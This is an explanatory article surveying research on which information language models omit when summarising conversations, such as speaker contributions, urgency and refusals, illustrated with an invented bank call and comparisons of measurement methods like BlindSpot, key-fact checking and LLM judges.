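# What language models leave out when they summarise conversations: speaker, position, urgency and sentiment

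## When is leaving something out of a summary a bias?

Conversation summarisation turns a record of people talking into a short text that conveys what they said. Companies and hospitals increasingly give this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In call centres, models write millions of summaries a day, according to *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025). Agents read the summaries to catch up on cases they take over, supervisors use them to assess staff, and auditors use them to check that the company followed the rules. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, including medical consultations, broadcast interviews, city council meetings and parliamentary committees.

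Speech recognition software usually converts the recorded conversation into a transcript that labels each speaker. An operator gives the transcript to the model with an instruction, which in Zhou and colleagues' test was "Summarize the above conversation". The model then produces the summary one word or word fragment at a time, computing each from the transcript and the words it has already produced. The summary is abstractive, meaning that it uses new wording instead of sentences copied from the transcript.

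Language models select what to include in a summary in the same computation that produces the wording, and researchers mostly infer that selection from the output. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports summaries of the same texts by 13 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, at 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, and tracks which information remained as the summaries got shorter. The models dropped information in a stable order, but that order matched only weakly what human experts rated as important.

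### A summary in which every sentence is true

This invented call to a bank has ten turns, each an uninterrupted stretch of speech by one speaker. The agent asks how he can help (turn 1). The customer says she has found a $480 charge from a shop she has never used, calls it fraud and wants the card cancelled "right now" (turn 2). The agent asks for her name and date of birth (turn 3). She gives them and adds that this is her third call about the charge (turn 4). He finds the payment and offers to refund $200 of it today (turn 5). She refuses because she wants the full $480 back (turn 6). He opens a dispute and tells her it will take ten working days (turn 7). She asks whether the card still works (turn 8). He cancels it while she waits and orders a new one (turn 9). She thanks him and the call ends (turn 10).

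A model might summarise the call like this:

> The customer reported a $480 charge as fraud. The agent verified her identity, offered a refund of $200 and opened a dispute. He cancelled the card and ordered a replacement. The customer thanked him.

Everything in the summary is true, but a colleague who opens the file next week will not learn that she wanted the card stopped at once, that she had called twice before, or that she refused the money. The refusal is probably the most serious omission. Because the summary mentions both an offer and thanks, a reader could easily suppose that she took the $200 and that the dispute is about the rest.

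If a summary of the same call stated that the agent had promised the full $480 by Friday, it would contain invented content, which researchers usually call hallucination. If it stated that the customer had asked for a $200 refund, it would give the right sum but the wrong speaker, which is misattribution. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, counts misattribution as a form of hallucination. The grouping makes sense for checking, because in both cases the summary contains a statement that a checker can compare with the transcript.

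An omission leaves no statement to check. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR*, which concerns summaries of patient records, that the checker has to go through the source, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. A single call summary that leaves out the customer's refusal may be an accident, but it is part of a pattern if summaries of thousands of calls tend to leave out customers' refusals and keep agents' offers.

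Omission in conversation summaries is a bias when it falls more on one kind of content than on another across many summaries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* why grading summaries one at a time can't reveal such a pattern. They compare two hypothetical systems that summarise product reviews. One nearly always gives the negative reviews too much room. The other is just as lopsided in any given summary, but favours the negative reviews about as often as the positive ones. Their unfairness scores, averaged over all summaries, can be the same, even though only the first system consistently favours one side. Li and colleagues therefore add a score for the whole collection, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

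Psychologists also use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Language models show this tendency too. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly injured deer that a friend could put down. In one version, the friend is waiting for word, and the model is asked whether to tell him to go ahead. In the other, he is about to do it, and the model is asked whether to stop him. A model that answers no both times favours inaction whatever happens to the deer. Gemma-3-12B did so in 55% of 218 scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6%. These results concern moral advice and are not evidence either way about what models drop from a transcript.

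### Every summary omits

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the transcript was on average about 24 times as long as the summary, a ratio called the compression factor. Meeting summaries can be even more compressed. The product-design meetings in Zhou and colleagues' collection average almost 8,900 tokens (words or word fragments), while their human-written summaries average 124. Summaries this short leave out most of what was said, so a missing remark does not by itself prove bias. Judging whether an omission is biased requires a standard for what the summary should have kept.

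The share of summaries judged incomplete depends heavily on the standard used. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators examine 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B of conversations between people and an AI assistant. The annotators found 73% of the summaries incomplete when any missing detail counted as an error, but only 30% when a summary just had to acknowledge that each turn took place. Even the stricter standard involved a judgement about importance, because it exempted greetings, which the researchers considered trivial. They call incompleteness a grey area and think the user should decide what a summary must include.

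Developers can also avoid the problem by not counting omissions at all. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for an automatic checker of AI-written clinical notes that its developers used in production. Under these instructions, information in the transcript but missing from the note was not an error, and the checker must not flag it. This rule spares doctors an alert for every omitted pleasantry, but it also means they get no alert when the note omits a symptom.

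### Three standards

Under the standard of **proportion to the transcript**, each kind of content should have the same share of the summary as of the source. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) is an early statement of this standard for social media posts, though it notes that different applications may call for different notions of fairness. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gives a small example from news, in which a proportional summary of two left-leaning articles, one centrist article and one right-leaning article is 50% left-leaning, 25% centrist and 25% right-leaning. A rival rule, equal representation, would give each side a third regardless of the input. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) lets users set any target, but uses proportion in its own experiments because a summary should compress the source and still follow its distribution.

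Mayilvaghanan and colleagues apply the proportional standard to calls. They label each turn in the call and each claim in the summary by speaker, sentiment, urgency and a dozen other dimensions, then compare each label's share of the turns with its share of the claims. By that test, the bank summary underrepresents the customer, who has five of the ten turns but only two of the seven claims (that she reported the charge and that she thanked the agent).

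A proportional standard takes its target from the transcript, so nobody has to decide what matters, but people do not talk in proportion to importance. Li and colleagues imagine a set of reviews in which two thirds are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third makes four different points. A proportional summary repeats the praise and scores better than one that covers more of the distinct points on both sides. In calls, repetition can itself be informative. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues treat a customer who keeps restating her problem as a sign of growing frustration. They also note that very short turns, such as "I don't consent", may be legally binding, yet a rule that counts turns gives that one no more weight than "okay".

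What counts as important in a text depends heavily on what the reader expects and already knows, as Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues argued in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019). They had people summarise 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. With no guidance, at least three of five people agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article, out of an average of nearly 17. When the summary had to answer three given questions, agreement more than doubled to 1.4 sentences, which is still low.

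Some methods take the summary's reader into account. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier system for medical consultations, MED-OMIT, that weighs each missing fact by how much it would change a simulated diagnosis. That is a sensible test for a doctor's note, but it is less obvious who will read a call centre summary. After the bank call, the next agent on the case needs to know about the refusal, while an analyst who sorts calls by type of problem needs only "card fraud".

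It is also unclear whether the reader's interest should decide what counts as bias. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) observes that earlier work had defined fairness towards the people who wrote the source texts and ignored the people who read the summaries. When the study asked readers to judge summaries of political tweets, their verdicts sometimes followed the balance between groups of writers and sometimes how fairly the summary represented the various opinions, depending on the topic. In the bank call, the customer has a stake in a record that she refused the offer, even if nobody at the bank has a use for it. Under a standard based only on the bank's needs, every summary could leave out her refusal without being counted as biased.

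Much of the research on omission compares a model's summary with one written by a human. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) defines an omission as content that appears in the human summary but is missing from the model's. In the paper's example, two friends, Adam and Karen, worry that a third is depressed, and Karen offers to ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The model's summary leaves out Adam, the worry and the word "psychologist", all of which are in the human summary.

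One person's choices may be idiosyncratic, so later work draws on more people or on substitutes for them. Lin and colleagues used the records of 5,000 hospital stays to train a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would carry over into the summary of the stay. The system flags an omission when the AI-written summary does not cover a highly ranked sentence. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro list the key facts of each conversation and then review its own list, and people ruled only on the facts that the model rejected. In customer service, people reviewed only about one in ten of the final key facts, so another model mostly took the place of the careful human.

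People are an imperfect standard for judging summaries. On the contested customer-service facts, Zhou and colleagues' annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This was the lowest figure among the six kinds of conversation; the highest was 0.67, for medical consultations. The quality of human summaries also varies. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), readers preferred human summaries of documents to those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models in 66 to 90% of comparisons. For recorded conversations, *Beyond Transcripts* (2026) found that people's first drafts were less informative than the best models' summaries, and that people matched the models only after several rounds of editing one another's work. The standard therefore depends heavily on the human summariser being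 careful. Using past employees' notes as the standard adds another risk. If a bank's staff have always noted what the agent did and seldom what the customer turned down, a system that learns from their notes will rank refusals as unimportant.

### Where the standards part on the bank call

The table shows what each standard would plausibly require for five parts of the call. The reader's column is split in two because the answer depends on who the reader is.

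| Part of the call | Proportion to the transcript | Next agent on the case | Analyst sorting calls by problem | Careful human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and identity check | About a quarter of the text | Drop | Drop | Drop, or a few words |
| Card cancelled "right now" | About a tenth | Drop, since the card is cancelled | Drop | Uncertain |
| Third call about the charge | About a twentieth | Keep | Drop | Keep |
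| Refusal of the $200 | About a tenth | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| Thanks at the end | About a tenth | Drop | Drop | Drop |

A tenth of a forty-word summary is four words, which is enough for either "she refused the refund" or "she thanked the agent". Proportion gives no reason to choose one over the other. The next agent and the careful human both have a clear preference, and they agree about the refusal and the third call.

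Urgency is harder to judge. The card has been cancelled by the end of the call, so a sensible colleague might write only "card cancelled". But the customer made her request in turn 2, and the agent didn't act on it until turn 9, after he had tried to settle for $200. A supervisor who wanted to know how quickly staff respond to fraud would need the words "right now" in the summary, or at least the order of events. So if a study finds that models leave out urgency, that may be a serious fault or ordinary good editing, depending on who reads the summaries and why.

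At the other extreme, a model could drop greetings from every summary. This would fit the definition of omission bias exactly, but it would be a fault only by the proportion standard in the table.

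## How can one measure what a summary left out?

Researchers measure omissions in two main ways. Some label everything in the transcript and the summary, for example by speaker or topic, and compare how common each label is in the two texts. This shows patterns across thousands of summaries but doesn't identify which remarks are missing. Others list the facts or turns that the summary should mention and check for each one. This finds specific omissions, but someone has to decide what goes on the list.

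Mayilvaghanan and colleagues compared labels, using a method they call BlindSpot. They did the study at Observe.AI, which sells software to call centres. The calls are private company data, so outsiders cannot repeat the study.

### How BlindSpot labels a call

The researchers report using 2,500 English-language calls from 12 sectors, including finance and healthcare. The calls average 37 minutes and 317 turns. Observe.AI's own speech recognition produced the transcripts, with about one error for every nine words.

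Twenty models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarised the transcripts in response to a short instruction such as "Generate a summary of the conversation". All of them date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

The rest of the process is automatic:

1. GPT-4o labels every turn of the transcript for sentiment, topic, urgency and other qualities. Ordinary software works out the speaker, the length of the turn and its position in the call.
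2. A language model splits the summary into propositions. "He cancelled the card and ordered a replacement" becomes two.
3. A language model goes through the transcript again and notes which propositions each turn expresses. One proposition can match several turns.
4. Each proposition receives labels too. For position, it takes the labels of the turns it matches. For sentiment, topic and speaker, GPT-4o labels the wording of the proposition itself.
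5. Software compares the labels of the turns with those of the propositions.

The 15 dimensions each have their own set of labels. Four concern content: entity types (such as names, dates and amounts), topics, solutions and repetition. Three concern structure: position, turn length and the order of events. Two concern roles: the speaker and what the agent did. The remaining six are language complexity, disfluency (hesitations and false starts), politeness, sentiment, shifts in emotion, and urgency.

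Some details of this procedure affect the results. GPT-4o reads the transcript in blocks of 50 turns, so if a customer makes the same complaint in turn 10 and turn 200, it can't detect the repetition. The written description and the published prompts also differ on urgency. In the description, a proposition takes its urgency from the turns it matches, but in the prompt, GPT-4o judges the proposition's own wording. On the bank call, "he cancelled the card" would count as urgent under the description, because it matches the turn where the customer says "right now", but not under the prompt.

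One person checked GPT-4o's labels for 1,000 pairs of turns and propositions and agreed with 93.7% of the labels. However, the reviewer was judging labels that GPT-4o had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely. Because there was only one reviewer, we also don't know how often two people would agree on labels as subjective as politeness. GPT-4o was also one of the 20 summarisers, but its result was almost exactly average, so there is no obvious sign that it favoured its own summaries.

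### The two scores

For each dimension, let P(c) be the share of turns in the transcript with label c, and Q(c) the share of propositions in the summary with that label. The fidelity gap is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

fidelity gap = ½ × Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

Coverage is the share of the transcript's label types that also occur in the summary:

coverage = (label types in both) ÷ (label types in the transcript)

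The researchers calculate both scores for each call and average them over all calls. The abstract describes coverage as the percentage of labels omitted, but the formula counts the labels kept, so a high figure is good. In the paper's first version, from August 2025, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used a different formula for the fidelity gap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives much smaller numbers. The average gap for position is 0.16 by the current formula and 0.02 by the older one.

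Suppose that each fifth of a call contains 20% of the turns. The summary takes 36% of its propositions from the first fifth, then 20%, 16%, 14% and 14% from the others. These shares differ from 20% by 16, 0, 4, 6 and 6 percentage points, which add up to 32. The fidelity gap is half of that, or 0.16. If the summary had 50 propositions, 18 would come from the first fifth, and closing the gap would mean replacing eight of those with propositions from later in the call. Coverage is 100%, because the summary includes something from every fifth.

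The gap does not show which parts of the call a summary over-represents, so a summary that took 36% of its propositions from the end and 14% from the beginning would also score 0.16.

### Scoring the bank call

In the invented bank call, the customer has five of the ten turns but only two of the seven claims in the summary, a speaker gap of 0.21. Speaker coverage is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the call had 300 turns and the summary reported only one sentence of hers.

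For position, each fifth of the call is two turns. The summary has one claim from each of the first four fifths and three from the last: the cancelled card, the replacement and the thanks. The gap is 0.23 and coverage is again 100%, even though the summary omits the customer's refusal of the $200 in turn 6. The third fifth still counts as covered because the summary includes the agent's offer from turn 5.

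Another BlindSpot dimension, solutions, might detect the refusal. Its labels include "rejected", for a solution that someone offered but nobody applied. GPT-4o would probably give turn 6 that label, and since none of the seven claims would have it, coverage of solutions would fall. The 15 dimensions together can therefore detect more omissions than any one of them, but only if there is a label for what was left out.

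Coverage counts types of entity, such as dates or email addresses, rather than individual entities. A summary that gives one of five dates has therefore covered dates completely, and one that leaves out the only email address has lost a whole type. Average coverage for entity types is 54%, the lowest of any dimension, so summaries omit nearly half of the types on average. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that summaries omit nearly half of all named entities, but the share of individual names, dates and amounts lost could be quite different from 46%.

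### How large a gap would chance produce?

Even a summariser with no preference for any part of a call would rarely match the call's proportions exactly. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues do not report how large a gap chance alone would produce, so the following estimate is not theirs.

Suppose a summary contains 25 propositions, each equally likely to come from any fifth of the call. Each fifth supplies five propositions on average, but it may supply three or eight in any one summary. The number follows a binomial distribution with 25 draws and a probability of 0.2, and its average distance from five is 1.57. Across all five fifths, the expected gap is therefore ½ × 5 × 1.57 ÷ 25, or about 0.16. With 15 propositions, the average distance from the expected three is 1.20, and the gap rises to 0.20.

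| Propositions in the summary | Expected gap, five equal fifths | Expected gap, two equal speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The bank summary has seven claims and a position gap of 0.23. This is lower than the average of 0.31 for random choice, even though three of the claims come from the end of the call.

The average position gap in the study is 0.161, about what chance would produce if each summary contained 25 propositions. The researchers do not report the actual number, but dividing the average transcript length by the average compression factor suggests around 215 tokens per summary. Zhou and colleagues split 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million facts, or 22 each, so around 25 propositions per summary is plausible.

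This doesn't show that the position gap is only chance, because real propositions are not independent draws. Models tend to describe an episode in several consecutive claims, which would make the chance gap larger. But BlindSpot's generous matching rule counts a turn if the proposition's content "can be reasonably inferred from it", so one proposition may match turns from several parts of the call, which makes the chance gap smaller.

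The published coverage figures suggest that this spreading matters. Average coverage for position is 98%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With an average that high, the standard deviation can be that large only if about 2% of summaries cover almost nothing and nearly all the others cover all five fifths of the call. The 2% are probably failed runs. If each summary had 15 propositions and each proposition matched one fifth at random, about 17% of summaries would miss at least one fifth. The summaries must therefore have had more than 15 propositions, or propositions that matched several parts of the call.

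A better test would keep the direction of each difference so that opposite errors cancel out, as they do in Li and colleagues' score for a whole collection of summaries. The fidelity gap instead adds up the errors regardless of direction. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also publish a chart of the labels that are consistently too common or too rare across all 20 models, which is more useful than the gap for studying bias. Negative sentiment and early parts of the call are too common, while friendly rapport-building and direct instructions are too rare.

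Chance also makes dimensions hard to compare. With 25 propositions, the gap expected from chance alone is 0.08 for two equally common labels and 0.36 for 22. BlindSpot has two labels for speakers in the transcript and 22 for topics. Some topics are far more common than others, which reduces this gap, but a dimension with many labels will still tend to look worse than one with few.

### The overall results

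Averaged over all models and dimensions, the fidelity gap was 0.268 and coverage was 80.7%. The average gap differed little between models, ranging from 0.258 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.289 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The gap varied much more between dimensions, from 0.12 for turn length to 0.73 for the order of events. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take the 0.73 as a sign that models often reorder events. But for this dimension, they compare the summary with an ideal in which everything is "in order", so any other label adds to the gap, including "omitted" and "added" as well as "shifted earlier" and "shifted later". A gap of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that models rearranged 73% of events.

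Models that wrote shorter summaries had larger gaps. The correlation between the compression factor and the gap was 0.72, and the two Gemini models had the largest gaps and the shortest summaries, at about a fortieth of the transcript's length. This is expected, since shorter summaries have to leave out more, but some of the correlation is probably a statistical artifact, because a summary with fewer propositions has a larger gap by chance.

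A more serious problem is that the published figures are inconsistent. An appendix gives the same two scores again with standard deviations, and for many dimensions the averages are very different. The table below compares seven of these dimensions.

| Dimension | Gap, main table | Gap, appendix | Coverage, main table | Coverage, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn length | 0.12 | 0.14 | 87% | 87% |
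| Entity type | 0.39 | 0.39 | 54% | 54% |
| Repetition | 0.35 | 0.36 | 62% | 62% |
| Agent action | 0.48 | 0.57 | 67% | 43% |
| Topic | 0.24 | 0.60 | 77% | 49% |
| Solution | 0.15 | 0.64 | 85% | 36% |
| Language complexity | 0.20 | 0.86 | 83% | 26% |

The researchers do not explain the difference. The appendix also repeats the overall average gap of 0.268, although its own rows average about 0.44. Results for position and speaker are nearly the same in both tables, so they are safer to use than those for sentiment, politeness and especially urgency, whose average coverage is 93% in one table and 19% in the other.

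The number of calls is also uncertain. The table describing the transcripts gives a count of 549 for turns and 605 for tokens, not 2,500. For 18 of the 20 models, the speaker coverage in the main table is a multiple of 1/605 to two decimal places. That would be very unlikely if the figures came from 2,500 calls, so at least some of the results probably rest on about 600. This is still a large sample for averages, and the uncertainty about its size matters less than the conflict between the tables.

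### Checking a summary against a list

In 2022, no collection of dialogue summaries had its omissions labelled, so Zou and colleagues built one, called OLDS. They used a human summary as the list of what to include. Their software picks the turns whose words overlap most with the human summary, then does the same for the model's. A turn counts as omitted if only the human summary draws on it, or if the human summary takes words from it that the model's summary lacks. In the conversation about the depressed friend, both summaries draw on the turn about the psychologist, but it counts as omitted because the model's summary lacks the word "psychologist".

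Three annotators checked 1,000 of these sets of labels and accepted 95.4% on average. The language models of the time, such as BART and T5, left something out in at least 70% of summaries, and in almost 90% for meetings and customer service. Zou and colleagues also trained systems to find the omitted turns without seeing the human summary. The best reached an F1 score of about 50%, where 100% would mean finding every omitted turn and flagging no others. The models in the study are far behind current ones, but it showed that researchers could label and count omissions.

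Using a human summary as the list of facts to check for is risky, because anything its writer left out won't be counted as an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* includes an audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of medical consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection, where missing facts were the most common kind, and 7.1 in the other.

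Zhou and colleagues avoided this by drawing their key facts from the transcript. Their main score for omission is the share of key facts that the summary contains:

| Type of conversation | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 80.2% | 91.1% |
| Meetings | 36.5% | 80.7% |
| All six types | 59.6% | 81.7% |

The choice of model matters a great deal here, whereas BlindSpot found little difference between models. One reason is that BlindSpot did not include GPT-5, which was released after the models it tested. Another is that a summary can add many facts without adding a new type of label. The customer-service conversations also average only 266 tokens, against 5,110 for the calls in BlindSpot, so the 91% figure can't be assumed to hold for a 37-minute phone call. The instruction didn't specify a length, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from writing more.

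The scoring is fairly reliable. Three repeated runs ranked the models almost identically, and the model that matched facts to summaries agreed closely with 1,871 human judgements. The list of facts is less certain, because the annotators' agreement on the contested facts had a kappa of 0.60 across all six types.

Checking a summary against key facts measures how much is missing, but not whether the omissions follow a pattern. Zhou and colleagues break the score down by type of conversation, but not by speaker or urgency. Neither their method nor BlindSpot currently checks whether, for example, summaries drop a customer's important facts more often than an agent's. Researchers could check this by labelling each key fact the way BlindSpot labels turns.

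A summary may also mention a fact but lose most of its detail. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) uses one score for whether an item appears at all and another for how much of its content survives, averaged over only the items that appear. In the bank summary, "opened a dispute" would count as present, even though the customer's wait of ten working days is missing. The pipeline's first score is called coverage, but it counts individual items, while coverage in BlindSpot counts types of label.

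All these methods need a way to decide whether a given fact is in the summary, and they usually ask a language model. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes changing the transcript instead. To test whether the summary includes the $200 offer, one would change the amount in the transcript to $300 and leave the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the transcript. The change should make the summary much less probable if it mentions $200, and should make little difference if it doesn't mention the offer. Someone still has to choose which fact to test, so the method can only check for omissions that are already suspected.

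Experts often disagree about which omissions matter. Lin and colleagues asked two doctors to review 250 possible omissions in 25 summaries of hospital stays, all flagged by their trained detector. At least one doctor considered 56% of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 28% meaningful. For a rival system based on GPT-5-mini, the figures were 33% and 7%. These summaries were of patient records, not conversations, but there is no reason to expect more agreement about what a summary of a call to a bank left out.

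### What human readers find

Ramnath and colleagues had two experienced human annotators check each of their 192 summaries of chats with an AI assistant for ten types of error and mark where each error occurred. The researchers settled any disagreements between the annotators. The chats had 4 to 20 turns, and the prompt was to cover all the key topics in a clear and concise paragraph.

Of the summaries, 29.7% left out at least one whole turn, typically just one and most often from the middle of the conversation, and 73.4% left out some detail. At least one invented, distorted or misattributed statement also appeared in 70.3% of the summaries.

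These rates are a poor guide to call centres, because a summary can cover every turn of a ten-turn chat, but no usable summary could cover every turn of a 317-turn call. The study's strength is that people identified the missing turns one by one, so one can test whether a machine can find them too.

### What LLM judges miss

Reading summaries this closely is expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the summary. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had GPT-4o score each call summary from 1 to 5. They prompted it to consider whether the summary was accurate, included all necessary information and stayed on topic.

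Across 20 models, those with higher average scores tended to have somewhat smaller fidelity gaps (correlation −0.46) and somewhat higher coverage (0.48). A few weak models account for much of the first correlation. Four models scored around 4 or below, including the tiny Llama 3.2 1B at 2.07. Among the other 16, which all scored above 4.6, the correlation between score and gap, calculated from the published averages, is only −0.22. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the highest scores, 4.85, but a larger gap and lower coverage than average.

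When the researchers later instructed nine of the models to give a fuller and more balanced account, coverage rose and the judge's score fell for all nine. The lower scores may have been justified, because most of the summaries became longer and the prompt told the judge to mark down irrelevant information. A weak correlation between the judge's score and the gap also does not prove that the judge fails to notice omissions, since the gap includes the loss of greetings and other unnecessary content.

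A fair test needs omissions that are certain and important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* provides such a test for medical consultation notes. Its lead author works for Composo, a company that runs LLM judges commercially. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In about three fifths of the pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation. In the rest, one note contained a fact the researchers had added or altered.

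The test compared eight versions of a judge, which differed in what they had to check, how they answered and how many times they were asked. When a note contained added or altered facts, the judges ranked it below the correct note in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a note omitted facts, they did so in 50 to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. A judge from a second model family was also worse at detecting omissions.

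In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no correct version to compare it with. Judges asked whether a note was both accurate and complete rejected 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct ones. Doctors don't seem to have particular trouble with omissions. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they found only a quarter to a third of either.

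Ramnath and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores 50%. On missed turns, GPT-5 reached 83%, its best result on any of the eight error types tested. Llama 3.1 70B reached 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60% and Qwen2.5 32B 55%. The researchers did not test whether the judges could find missing details, which were far more common.

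The wording of the task may have helped. The judges had to assess each turn of the conversation separately, so they always had a particular piece of text to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that this kind of question works better than asking whether anything is missing. One of its methods first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one. It caught 25% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones. A single long prompt with the same two steps caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both methods often failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

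## Whose words are left out?

Summaries of two-person calls almost never leave out a speaker completely. Average speaker coverage was 98% across the 20 models that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested. Because a call has only two speakers, at most about 4% of the summaries can have omitted one entirely.

The summaries were less accurate about how much each speaker contributed. The average speaker gap was 0.148, which means a customer with half the turns would get about 35% or 65% of the claims in the summary. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.08 in a summary of 25 claims, so models may favour one speaker, but the score doesn't show which one. Part of the gap may also come from the labels, because GPT-4o could label a summary claim "misc", whereas every turn in the transcript belongs to either the agent or the customer.

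GPT-4o also chose the speaker label from the wording of the claim, so the label shows whom the claim is about rather than who supplied the information. For example, "The customer learned that the dispute would take ten working days" would probably be labelled as the customer's, although the agent supplied the information.

### How a speaker can appear while most of what they did disappears

Even a perfect speaker score doesn't guarantee that the summary includes what matters. Suppose a model summarised the invented bank call like this:

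> The customer called about a charge and gave her name and date of birth. The agent opened a dispute, cancelled the card and ordered a replacement.

This summary makes three claims about each speaker, and each speaker had five of the ten turns, so the speaker gap is zero and coverage is 100%. But it omits that she refused the $200, had already called twice and demanded that the card be cancelled at once.

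Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that summaries also leave out some of what agents do. They sorted agents' actions into nine types, such as asking for information, confirming that the customer understood, building rapport and transferring the call. On average, summaries included 67% of the types an agent used according to one of the study's tables, but 43% according to another, conflicting table.

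Some of this loss is harmless. A summary doesn't need to report two of the nine types: acknowledgements, such as "uh-huh" or "got it", and silence or minimal replies. Whether it should report rapport depends on who reads it. The next agent on the case doesn't need to know that a colleague was kind to an angry customer, but a supervisor who uses the summary to assess that colleague does.

The summaries also included too few directives, the concrete steps an agent tells a customer to take. These matter to almost every reader. If an internet provider's agent tells a customer to restart her router and the summary records only that he "helped with the connection", the next agent may well ask her to restart it again.

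Mayilvaghanan and colleagues think models turn calls into "simplified, problem-focused narratives", because statements of the problem are over-represented. This would explain why both speakers appear in nearly every summary even though much of what they did is missing. Such a narrative needs someone who has the problem and someone who deals with it, and one or two claims are enough to establish each role.

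The study can't show whether summaries leave out as much of what customers say as of what agents say, because it has no matching labels for customers. The researchers left these out because customers' turns are "typically reactive" and lack the standard roles that agents have. A few labels in other dimensions, such as "complaint" and "rejected", are relevant to customers. But no score measures how often summaries keep customers' requests, questions or refusals, which is probably what customers would most like to know.

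A company can ask for summaries that cover what both speakers said. *AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the British bank NatWest that summarises about 12,000 customer conversations a month, initially with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The bank chose six themes for the summaries at a workshop with its advisers. One theme pairs the client's requests with the adviser's commitments, and another pairs the client's questions with the adviser's answers. None is specifically about offers that the client turned down. Advisers left 89% of summaries unedited in a two-week check, but this doesn't show that the summaries represented clients well, since an adviser may not notice or mind that a client's objection is missing.

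### Reconstructing each speaker's contribution

A summary of a debate can leave out many more speakers. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested how well models represent each speaker when summarising 50 European Parliament debates. The debates contain 1,242 speeches, about 25 per debate, by 708 speakers from seven party groups. They date from 2005 and 2006 because the study needed official translations, which the Parliament later stopped producing.

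The study, later revised, covers five models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The newest dates from October 2025. Each model summarised every debate from both the official English translation and the original multilingual transcript. Using four methods of summarising, the models produced 2,000 summaries.

To score a summary, the researchers gave it to another model, Qwen3, together with the name of one speaker. Using only the summary, Qwen3 had to reconstruct which issues that person raised, what position they took, how they argued for it and what they proposed. Software then compared this reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary never mentioned the speaker, the reconstruction was empty and scored zero.

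This method could detect the omission in the bank call that the speaker gap misses. A model given the summary above could reconstruct that the customer called about a charge and identified herself, but not that she refused an offer, so the reconstruction would be a poor match for what she said.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the need for their method with an invented debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of this debate with two common measures and with their own.

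| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. An accurate paraphrase shares hardly any, so it scores close to zero. A summary that leaves out Ringo but keeps all the word pairs from John and Paul scores much higher. BERTScore allows for different wording by matching each word with the one closest to it in meaning. But when it compares the whole summary with the whole debate, it doesn't account for who said what. The score barely changes if the summary swaps John's and Paul's opinions, because the words are almost the same, or if it leaves out Ringo, because his pastries are close in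 meaning to John's doughnuts.

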